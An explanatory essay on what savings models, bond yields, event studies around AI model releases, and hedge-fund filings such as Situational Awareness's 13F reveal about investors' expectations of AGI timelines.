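Wealth might also determine who gets the income that AI takes from workers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) explores how people would save if they believed this.

All households in the model start with the same wealth and the same forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI does all the work. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of them is its wealth raised to a power λ, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every household:

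shareᵢ = wealthᵢ^λ ÷ Σ wealthⱼ^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share regardless of wealth. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. If λ is 4, a household with twice the wealth gets sixteen times as much.

A dollar saved before AI arrives earns its usual return and now also buys a claim on future wages. Suppose λ is 1 and there are only two households, each with $100. If one saves an extra $10, its share rises from 50% to 52.4%. If both do, each still has 50% but has given up $10 of spending. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

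The race makes households save about 80% of the economy's output at first. Without the race (λ = 0), they would spend more than the economy produced for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. People with the same forecast of AI can therefore save a great deal or nothing, depending on whether they expect their wealth to decide their place afterwards.

Interest rates also rise in the model. Only ownership of productive capital counts towards the claim on AI's earnings, so lenders give up part of that claim and want compensation. The one-year rate is 9.85% with one set of AI forecasts and 16.34% with another, compared with about 3% when wealth does not affect claims on AI's earnings.

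Maresca describes the savings rates as extreme and expects real households to respond less. The model's forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and most people don't share them. The model also leaves out catastrophe. It assumes that AI's earnings go to the wealthy, without modeling the markets or politics that would cause this, so the results can't show that saving will secure anyone a share. They do suggest that one person's extra saving brings less of an advantage if everyone else saves more too.

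### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who expects a catastrophe can't profit from an ordinary bet on it, since nobody would be left to pay or to spend the winnings. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will kill everyone, avoided this problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay Yudkowsky $100 upfront (Caplan, 2017). If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky or his heirs owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

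Caplan thought of the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner commented that it was just a loan, and asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended.

A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere is better off doing that. At a real rate of 3%, a $100 loan would grow to about $147 by 2030, which would also go unpaid after a catastrophe. The bet makes sense only for someone who can't get such a loan. If that person would be willing to borrow at 3%, the bet breaks even when the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is about 27%.

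Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet is poor evidence that he thought the risk was that high. He wrote under Caplan's post that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

No one else took the same terms until 2026, when Caplan gave Greg Colburn $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) notes that this doubles his money in less than four years. Colburn is therefore paying more than 18% a year above inflation, and by the same calculation he would have to put the chance of disaster at about 44% to break even.

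Caplan also wrote that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, which he thinks anyone who believed the forecast would obviously do. But few lenders will make a large loan to someone without good income or collateral, and the pessimist has to want what the money can buy now. A person who gives disaster a 30% chance also has a 70% chance of having to repay the loan, possibly after losing a job to AI.

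## Do market prices show that investors expect AGI soon?

Bond prices in late 2026 give little sign that investors expect AI to cause explosive growth or human extinction within the next decade. If many investors saved less or borrowed more because they expected to become rich or die soon, interest rates would rise and bond prices would fall. Bond prices are a much poorer guide to when AGI will arrive, because AGI could arrive without causing explosive growth or extinction.

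### Why a boom and a disaster would both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. In a paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), they defined the two cases as AI raising world economic growth above 30% a year and AI causing human extinction.

The size of the effect follows from a single saver's choice. Let C₀ be what the saver spends this year, C₁ what the saver will spend next year, and u′(C) the usefulness of an extra dollar to someone who spends C. Lending a dollar now costs the saver u′(C₀). It brings back 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate, and each of those is worth u′(C₁). The saver marks this down for impatience, at a yearly rate ρ, and for the chance δ that everyone dies before the loan comes due. People keep lending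 until the cost equals the expected benefit:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

E stands for the average over possible futures. Economists commonly assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), and they call γ risk aversion. If γ is 1, someone who spends twice as much gets half as much from an extra dollar. If γ is 2, they get a quarter as much. Suppose spending grows at an average rate g, and growth varies around that average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then E[u′(C₁)] is u′(C₀) multiplied by e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives:

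r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Impatience, extinction risk and growth all raise the rate. Uncertainty about the future lowers it, because people save more as a precaution. The table leaves uncertainty out and sets impatience at 1% a year.

| Expected future | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 31% | 61% |
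| 2% growth, 5% extinction risk each year | 8% | 10% |

Chow and colleagues give the example of real interest rates jumping from 3% to 31%. Precautionary saving could cancel that increase only if growth were extremely uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points a year when γ is 1.

There is some evidence that people save this way. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both cases involve risks to individuals, and nobody has measured how a risk to everyone affects interest rates.

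Chow and colleagues could use the bond market itself to study growth. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, high yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next decade or more. The records start no earlier than 1985 and the periods overlap, so there are few independent cases. According to Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, their June 2026 revision still finds that countries with higher growth expectations have higher real rates. It also lists models in which growth leaves rates unchanged or lowers them.

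### How high are real interest rates?

Payments on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), a type of US government bond, rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. The ten-year yield was below −1% in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In September 2026, the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at 2.653%, the highest rate at such a sale since 2008, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026). By early December 2026, the yield was 2.95%, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

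The yield of 2.95% is close to the 3% in the first row of the table partly by luck. The same inputs would have given 3% in March 2022, when the actual yield was about four percentage points lower. Central banks, government borrowing and demand for safe assets can therefore move real yields almost as much as a 5% yearly risk of extinction would, so a change of one or two points could easily have nothing to do with AI.

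Investors may also think a boom is possible without being sure of it. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 30% after four years and remain there. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives these yields:

| Chance of the boom | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| Certain | 17.5% | 24.0% |

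The 30-year yield barely responds until the boom is likely. After 26 years of 30% growth, a bond's repayment would be worth almost nothing to its owner, so a 50% chance of the boom roughly halves the bond's price. Spread over 30 years, that lower price adds only about 2.3 percentage points to the annual yield. The 10-year yield is therefore a better test of short timelines, and at 2.95% it is far below the 7.8% that a 50% chance would imply. The effect of a 10% chance would be hard to distinguish from other influences on yields.

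The rise from 1.6% to 2.95% since 2022 could be evidence that investors are starting to expect AGI, but there are other explanations. If the prospect of this boom explained the whole rise, it would imply about a one in six chance of the boom. In September the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate for the first time since 2023. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February had been in real yields. The economist Tom Lawler compared three models, which attributed much of the 2026 rise in Treasury yields to higher expected short-term rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Investors would expect higher short-term rates if they foresaw an AI boom or if they expected the Federal Reserve to keep fighting inflation.

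AI companies are also borrowing heavily. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put capital spending at $750–850 billion a year and compared it to a federal stimulus package. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) expect this borrowing to be large and persistent, and to add to the supply of long-term debt that investors must absorb. Lenders can demand higher yields because of this extra supply without having any view on AGI. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the effect is strongest when AI companies' bonds are close substitutes for government bonds. AI companies' bonds have become weaker substitutes since late 2025, as investors have begun to demand more interest from many of these companies.

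### What happens to yields when a lab releases a new model

Many other things affect the level of yields, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields change around AI news. The first version of their paper, from 2025, covered model releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

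Yields on US government bonds fell around these release dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. That fits with labs giving outsiders early access, as OpenAI did when it let the evaluation group METR test GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

The economists then divided the releases by how a forecast changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. They used the forecast of when a single AI system will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around those 17.

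An average fall of 0.1 points is small next to ordinary market movements. In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi therefore tested whether chance alone could produce their result. In a random-date test, they drew 5,000 sets of dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set, and counted how often these gave changes as large as the real ones. In a sliding test, they kept the real dates and shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The sliding test still works if labs time their releases in response to one another, but it needs a long run of later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

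Each p-value below is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers often treat p-values under 0.05 as statistically significant. The p-values are already adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Sliding, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Sliding, 30 days either side |
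|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI forecast | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later AGI forecast | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

They also ranked the releases by how far the AGI forecast moved and by how far yields moved. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61 over the shorter window, and the p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. Over the longer window the correlation dropped to 0.22, which chance could easily explain.

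Other events on the same dates could also have moved yields. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, and investors rushed into government bonds. Dropping any single date changed the results little, but dropping certain sets of two or three made the results statistically insignificant. The fall around the 17 releases remained at long maturities after the economists controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. But 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. The evidence that yields fall around good news about AI is fairly strong for a window of a few weeks and weak beyond that.

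### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Yields fell, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reprinted the abstract of the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answered the title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it. Whether they are right depends on why yields fell.

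In the simplest model, yields fall because investors expect less growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or abundance so complete that money stops mattering. With γ at 2, the average release would have to cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

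These totals are hard to believe. A loss of 1.47 points would remove about half or more of the usual 2–3% US growth rate. A 2.93-point cut in the risk is possible only if investors had put the yearly risk at 2.93% or more. The ten-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the other terms in the formula would have had to add up to less than −1.3%.

A change in the extreme risk also can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should move their prices by the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds rose relative to TIPS around the releases, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

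Yields could also fall while growth expectations rise, if most of the growth goes to people who own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain nothing from AI shares and may fear for their wages, so they save more. By contrast, in Maresca's 2025 model of households racing to build up wealth, expectations of AI raised one-year interest rates to 10–16%. Whether rates rise or fall in Maresca's work therefore depends on who gains and what their savings buy.

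Andrews and Farboodi describe another way AI could lower interest rates, suggested by the economist Ricardo Caballero. Rich households save a larger share of what they gain, so a boom in AI shares leaves them with more money to lend. The bond manager PIMCO thinks AI could hold rates down for several years, even if it raises growth later (*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*).

**Safer government debt.** In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) argue that faster growth makes US government bonds safer. Using Congressional Budget Office estimates, they calculate that when growth slows, federal spending falls by only about eight cents for each dollar of lost tax revenue. Faster growth therefore leaves the government with more money to pay its lenders. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3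 trillion, or about 4%, and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced it in. These estimates already account for faster growth raising real interest rates.

On this reading, a tiny improvement in expected growth, far short of anything like AGI, is enough to explain a fall of 0.1 points around a release. But if investors thought the debt had become safer, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. Lustig and colleagues also admit that Congress might give the extra revenue away. It did so with the surpluses of the late 1990s, through the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

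None of these readings explains why yields fell when AGI forecasts moved earlier but didn't rise when forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were mildly good news. Around those 13 dates, the Metaculus forecast for human-level AI by 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. The difference comes almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has been above 95% since autumn 2023.

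### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, which means the lab keeps them on its own computers, whereas anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open-weight ones from labs such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

By 15 trading days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields had fallen by 0.13–0.18 percentage points relative to trend, while after an open release they had risen by 0.11–0.15 points. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but in some tests the rise after open releases was indistinguishable from the ordinary trend. When Björkegren combined both kinds of release, the effect was too close to zero to detect.

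It is difficult to treat yields as a measure of when investors expect AGI, because yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed model releases even though Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI dates by similar amounts. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that brought AGI forecasts earlier and those that pushed them later. That difference is the main pattern reported in Andrews and Farboodi's paper. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, the pattern remained but was less statistically significant.

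Björkegren offers several possible explanations. An open model lets many companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may borrow to do so, which would push yields up. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed models to concentrate them in a few companies, which would fit the explanation based on wealthy savers. Or the release dates may coincide with other events.

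### Why share prices can't settle the question

Chip and memory shares have moved more than bonds, but their boom is not clearly better evidence that investors expect AGI, because good news about AI affects share prices in two opposing ways. It raises expected profits, but it can also raise interest rates, which lowers share prices. Trammell separates dividends from share prices for this reason. Extinction risk also lowers share prices, so an index could stay flat while investors became both more hopeful about AI and more afraid of it.

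The forum post *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* makes this point and adds that a market index covers only listed companies. If investors expected transformative AI within 12 months but thought only OpenAI would build it, no index would reflect that expectation.

A commenter on the same post replied that chip makers are a better guide than the whole market, because investors who expected rapid growth would expect chip makers to profit more than other companies. Higher interest rates reduce the value of all shares, so a rise in chip makers' shares relative to the rest does suggest higher expected profits. But those profits could come from years of heavy spending on data centres that never leads to AGI. Some buyers may also pay extra for AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, as in Chen's model. In Andrews and Farboodi's test, neither Nvidia nor the S&P 500 moved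 much differently around releases than on random dates.

*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' spending instead of their share prices. Andrews and Farboodi report that the capital spending of large technology companies, combined with industry forecasts, implied high expected growth for the whole economy, with wide uncertainty. The people who approve this spending are closer to the technology than most bondholders, but they also have more to gain from believing in it.

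### What bond yields say about dates

In 2023 Chow and colleagues wrote that low yields meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or that investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. They thought the market was "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years. Halperin, one of those colleagues, made a narrower claim in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March. He noted that the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and said this was evidence against growth of 30%, or even 10%, any time soon. He added that growth of 5%, which would beat the peak of the late 1990s, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

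AGI could arrive in that gap. Software that can do nearly all intellectual work would still depend on people or machines to build houses, run clinical trials and lay power lines, so growth might rise to 5% and stay there for years before rising further. With γ at 1, that would add about three percentage points to real yields if investors were certain of it, and less than one point if they gave it a 25% chance. A bond investor could therefore share Aschenbrenner's date for AGI and still accept a 2.95% yield.

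Low yields could also be consistent with a belief in much faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth is "not really one thing". One of the exceptions in the 2026 revision of Chow and colleagues' paper depends on the kind of growth. If AI mostly produced more of what people already buy, each extra dollar would soon matter less. But if it invented a treatment that added 20 healthy years to a person's life, a dollar saved for that treatment could be worth more than a dollar today. People expecting that kind of growth might save more, which would hold yields down.

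Yields also reflect the views of everyone who lends, weighted by how much money they have. The US government's debt has a market value of about $32 trillion. Even the highest estimate of Situational Awareness's size, $45 billion, is about 0.14% of that, so people with short timelines have too little money to set the price. Few of them bet against bonds, since the bet can lose money for years and some would rather spend their savings. Bond prices are therefore weak evidence of what people inside the labs expect, and a saver who trusts those people more than pension funds and foreign central banks can reasonably give bond prices less weight.

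The evidence from model releases doesn't show when investors expect AGI either. Andrews and Farboodi estimated the implied changes in growth and risk from yields covering 10 to 20 years ahead, from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s. The strongest sign that bond investors expected an AI boom soon would be a ten-year real yield of 5–8%, which corresponds to a 25–50% chance in the example above. Even then, anyone treating the yield as a forecast would first have to rule out a surge in government or corporate borrowing as the cause.

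## What does a portfolio reveal about its owner's timeline?

A portfolio reveals more about how its owner expects prices to move than about when they expect AGI. People with very different timelines buy the same shares, and the public can see only part of what a fund owns. Spending or borrowing that makes sense only if AGI is near would be better evidence, but few investors have done much of either.

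### How much can one purchase prove?

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a purchase should change their opinion of the buyer's timeline. Suppose there are 1,000 fund managers, some of whom buy shares in memory-chip makers.

| What the manager expects | Managers | Proportion who buy memory shares | Buyers | Share of all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2028 | 50 | 80% | 40 | 11% |
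| Two more years of data-centre building, with no view on AGI | 450 | 60% | 270 | 75% |
| Neither | 500 | 10% | 50 | 14% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 360 | 100% |

Before the purchase, an outsider should give a manager a 5% chance of expecting AGI by 2028. Afterwards the chance is:

P(AGI by 2028 | buys) = (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 11%

Most of that increase comes from the managers who expect neither AGI nor more building, since few of them buy. The purchase does little to distinguish managers who expect AGI from those who expect only more building, because the first group is only a third more likely to buy.

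The size of a bet is more informative than its direction. The Free Press likened Aschenbrenner's approach to "going full Kelly", after the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. For shares, the amount to hold per dollar of capital is roughly the expected yearly return above the interest rate, divided by the square of the share's yearly volatility. At 60% volatility, an investor following the formula who expects to earn 36% above the interest rate would hold $1 of shares per dollar of capital. Holding $4, the highest ratio that CNBC reported for Situational Awareness, would require an expected return of 144% above the interest rate.

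Someone who follows the formula and borrows that much must be extremely confident that share prices will rise over the coming year, but not necessarily that AGI is near. An investor who is sure of AGI in 2027 but thinks prices already reflect it should hold far less. A reckless investor with much more modest expectations might also hold $4 of shares, so outsiders can't tell whether such a holding reflects confidence or recklessness.

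### What Form 13F leaves out

Congress passed the law behind Form 13F in 1975 to give the public more information about institutional investors' holdings. The SEC's guidance tells managers to report only securities on an official list, mainly US-traded shares and funds and some options on them. Managers must leave out short positions and not subtract them from the shares they own. A manager who owns $100 million of Micron and has shorted $100 million of it therefore reports a $100 million holding, even though the fund would neither gain nor lose money if Micron's price changed.

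Managers report options they hold but not options they have sold to others. They can also ask the SEC to keep a position confidential for up to a year, and then ask for longer. People who invest only their own money don't file at all, so outsiders know only what these investors choose to post about their portfolios.

kiankyars adds swaps to the list of omissions. In a typical swap, a bank pays the fund whatever a share gains and the fund pays the bank whatever it loses, so the fund can bet on the share without owning it. At Situational Awareness, these gaps hid a great deal.

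| What the form omits | What outsiders could not see |
|---|---|
| Short positions | Bets against software companies such as Adobe, Salesforce and Intuit |
| Private companies | Stakes in Anthropic, Fluidstack and MatX |
| Shares listed only abroad | SK Hynix in Seoul and Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker |
| Loans and swaps | How much the fund had borrowed |
| Options the fund had sold | Whether its puts were one half of a larger trade |
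| Trades between quarter-ends | The sale of 1.6 million Core Scientific shares on 20 August 2025 and the larger purchases that followed from 9 September |

CNBC's Faber named Adobe in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (2026), and The Free Press named the other two software companies. The Core Scientific trades became public only through the fund's Schedule 13D filings.

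By kiankyars's calculation, the filing for the end of 2025 covered about 59.5% of the fund's gross assets. By 30 September 2026, the fund reported $1.58 billion, according to 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an article on Tencent's news site. That was at most about 16% of the fund, which was worth more than $10 billion. The largest shareholding in the filing was SharonAI, an Australian cloud company. The filing did not include the fund's Anthropic stake, which was worth roughly ten times as much.

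The missing holdings would also have given outsiders the best evidence of the owner's views on AGI. An investor who expects only more data centres has good reason to own CoreWeave or Bloom Energy, but less reason to own a frontier lab and short the companies whose products its models might replace.

Filings are also out of date by the time they appear. Situational Awareness's filing for 31 March 2026 was due on Friday 15 May, and the fund filed it the following Monday. By then the portfolio it showed was 48 days old, and chip shares had risen sharply.

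### Were the 2026 puts a bet against AI?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 13F filing for the first quarter of 2026 contained puts with a notional value of $8.46 billion, including $2.04 billion on a chip-sector fund and $1.57 billion on Nvidia. Many readers thought Aschenbrenner, who had written essays on AGI, had turned against AI. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F* described the puts as a bet against AI chips, and one widely shared post suggested that he had "just called the top". The newsletter writer Linas also read the puts as bearish but warned that "directional intent cannot be confirmed from the filing alone".

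There is little evidence that the fund was betting against AI as a whole. On the same date it owned $3.86 billion of shares, nearly all in companies that depend on AI spending, and it bought many more shares in memory companies over the next three months.

The puts may instead have been insurance for those holdings. If investors lose faith in AI, chip makers and AI cloud companies tend to fall together, so puts on the first group would offset losses on the second. The fund had combined puts with shares before. In June 2025 it held puts covering $570 million of the chip-sector fund, alongside $1.1 billion of shares. That September it owned $563 million of CoreWeave shares and held puts on $192 million of them, which is hard to explain except as insurance or a trade on price swings. By December it no longer held any of these puts.

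The size of the 2026 puts doesn't rule out insurance. They covered more than twice the value of the fund's reported shares, but this notional value exaggerates their effect. A put with a strike price well below the current share price might gain only 20 cents when the share falls by $1. If all the puts were like that, they would have offset a small fall in about $1.7 billion of shares. If the strike prices were close to the market price, each put would gain nearer 45 cents, and together the puts would have offset a small fall in about $3.8 billion of shares, almost exactly what the fund reported.

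The fund's next trades are a better objection to the view that its bearish options were insurance. In the second quarter it cut its bearish options on Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD while adding to its memory shares. A manager who wanted insurance would normally buy more as the holdings grew, unless it had become too expensive.

The positions of Aschenbrenner's fund fit better with a judgement about prices than with a change in his timeline. In 2024 he thought Nvidia was cheap because analysts were underestimating its sales. By early 2026 Nvidia had reached the sales he predicted, so that reason for owning it had largely gone. He could think that processors were now expensive compared with memory and power, and still expect AGI in 2027. The fund also held calls on SanDisk, and both calls and puts on Micron and TSMC. Inabinet (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F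 Quarterly Investment Disclosure*, read the calls as selective bets on volatility. If a share trades at $100, and a put and a call at that price cost $10 each, someone who holds both until they expire profits if the share moves by more than $20 in either direction.

An investor might also buy puts on Nvidia because they expect AGI soon and think AI will design better chips than Nvidia's engineers. In a letter to clients dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner wrote that Nvidia "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" if AI keeps improving itself (Landymore, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*). But an investor acting on that belief would want options lasting several years and would have little reason to drop them after a few months, as the fund did in both 2025 and 2026.

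The most likely explanation for the puts is that the fund wanted insurance and thought certain chip companies were expensive. Confirming this would require knowing the puts' strike prices, expiry dates and cost, along with any options the fund had sold. Those details still wouldn't show when Aschenbrenner expected AGI, because someone expecting it in 2040 could have held the same puts for the same reasons.

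### Motives other than belief

A manager who shares in clients' profits but not their losses has a reason to take big risks whatever the forecast. In March 2026 the people who ran Situational Awareness owned about 4% of it. A manager who owned 4% of a $1 billion fund and kept 20% of the clients' profits would make $80 million on the stake and $384 million in fees if the fund tripled, and would lose $40 million if the fund lost everything. Leaving aside reputation and future business, the manager would make money on average even with a 10% chance of tripling and a 90% chance of losing everything, although the clients would lose badly on average.

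Aschenbrenner reportedly put almost all his own wealth into the fund. This is evidence that he sincerely expected its investments to rise, because a $40 million loss hurts much more if it is everything the manager has. But the investments could rise without AGI.

A dramatic forecast helps a new manager stand out when raising money. Several of Aschenbrenner's former OpenAI colleagues regarded him as a lucky novice "repackaging hype into a hedge fund pitch", according to Fortune (2025). A manager who had raised money on an AGI thesis would also find it awkward to buy supermarket stocks, even after concluding that they were the better investment.

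Followers searched the quarterly filings of Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund for clues to the next hot AI share (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article describing the "Leopold trade" of buying data-centre suppliers and betting against vulnerable software companies. An investor who copies this trade because it is fashionable holds an AGI believer's portfolio without necessarily having any timeline.

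An AGI sceptic who expects enthusiasm to grow can buy the same AI shares as a believer, planning to sell them to later buyers in six months.

### Better signs of a short timeline

An action is good evidence of a short timeline if people without one would rarely take it. Buying memory shares fails this test. The five actions below are better evidence, listed from weakest to strongest.

Many clients of the Situational Awareness fund agreed to leave their money in for years, which makes it less likely that they invested to sell as soon as enthusiasm peaked. But investors in private companies routinely accept ten-year lock-ups without any view on AGI, and the fund's manager can still buy and sell every day.

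Some savers on LessWrong have bought index calls that expire in two to five years and pay only if the index rises enormously by then. Someone who expects steady growth has little use for them. Suppose 20% of the AGI believers in the imaginary group above buy such calls, along with 2% of those expecting more building and 1% of the rest. About 42% of the buyers would then be AGI believers, compared with 11% of the buyers of memory shares. Situational Awareness's best-known calls are weaker evidence, because the fund didn't report when they expired and Intel could recover without AGI. It reported calls on exactly 20,237,400 Intel shares in four consecutive quarterly filings.

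Long-term borrowing can suggest a short timeline, because someone who expects to be dead or extremely rich in ten years should be glad to spend money now and repay it then. Ordinary mortgages are weak evidence, since most homeowners have them. A high interest rate is stronger evidence. Greg Colbourn agreed to pay Caplan more than 18% a year above inflation until 2030, which few people without a short timeline would accept, although at $250 he could afford to be wrong. By contrast, the loans that nearly ruined Situational Awareness had no fixed repayment date.

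Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. A person who expects only a boom in data centres would save more to invest in it. Plenty of people fail to save for ordinary reasons, so not saving is the strongest evidence of a short timeline when someone, like Soares, could afford to save and explained the choice. He has kept the money he had already saved, though, and the better-known forecasters don't seem to have announced that they are spending their savings.

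**Refusing pay that arrives late.** Technology companies often pay partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Suppose an engineer can have $400,000 of shares, a quarter vesting at the end of each year, or $250,000 in cash today. If the share price stays level and the engineer has no other reason to want cash, taking the cash makes sense only if the chance of money becoming useless is at least 18% a year, or about 55% over four years. This is the strongest of the five signs because the dates and the amount given up are both specific, and the amount is large. It also seems to be the rarest, with no well-known example among people who have published short timelines.

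The last three signs can identify only people who think money will soon stop mattering. Aschenbrenner, whose timeline is among the shortest, reportedly plans to save money to buy galaxies. He and Soares could agree on the year AGI arrives and still do opposite things with their savings.

### Stated dates and holding periods

Fund managers' stated dates often have little connection with how long they can hold their positions.

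| Investor | Stated date | Longest commitment | Shortest commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness until July 2026 | AGI by 2027 | Clients' money, much of it locked up for years | Bank loans subject to margin calls at any time |
| Situational Awareness in November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2028 | Anthropic stake, which it can't sell freely | Listed shares and options, without loans |
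| SoftBank | Superintelligence in about 2034 | OpenAI stake | $40 billion loan due within a year |

Even without margin calls, Situational Awareness did not hold many positions for long. It reported six holdings at the end of 2024, and kiankyars's tables show it sold all of them within a year. The 2024 essays described a build-out lasting until 2030, so the fund was trading on which part of the AI supply chain would rise next, not simply waiting for AGI.

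The November letter connects the holdings to the date more closely. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reported that Aschenbrenner expects most of today's companies to lose their value on the way to superintelligence. His 2028 date is the earliest year in the range he gave in 2024, which was 2028 to 2030 according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*.

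According to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), his strategy is to own computing power and memory that earn high rents for a limited period, and to avoid paying for profits in the distant future. A short timeline can greatly change what a company is worth. If a company earns $10 a year forever and investors want a 10% return, it is worth $100. If AI destroys the business after three years, it is worth about $25. To still be worth $100, it would have to earn about $40 a year for those three years.

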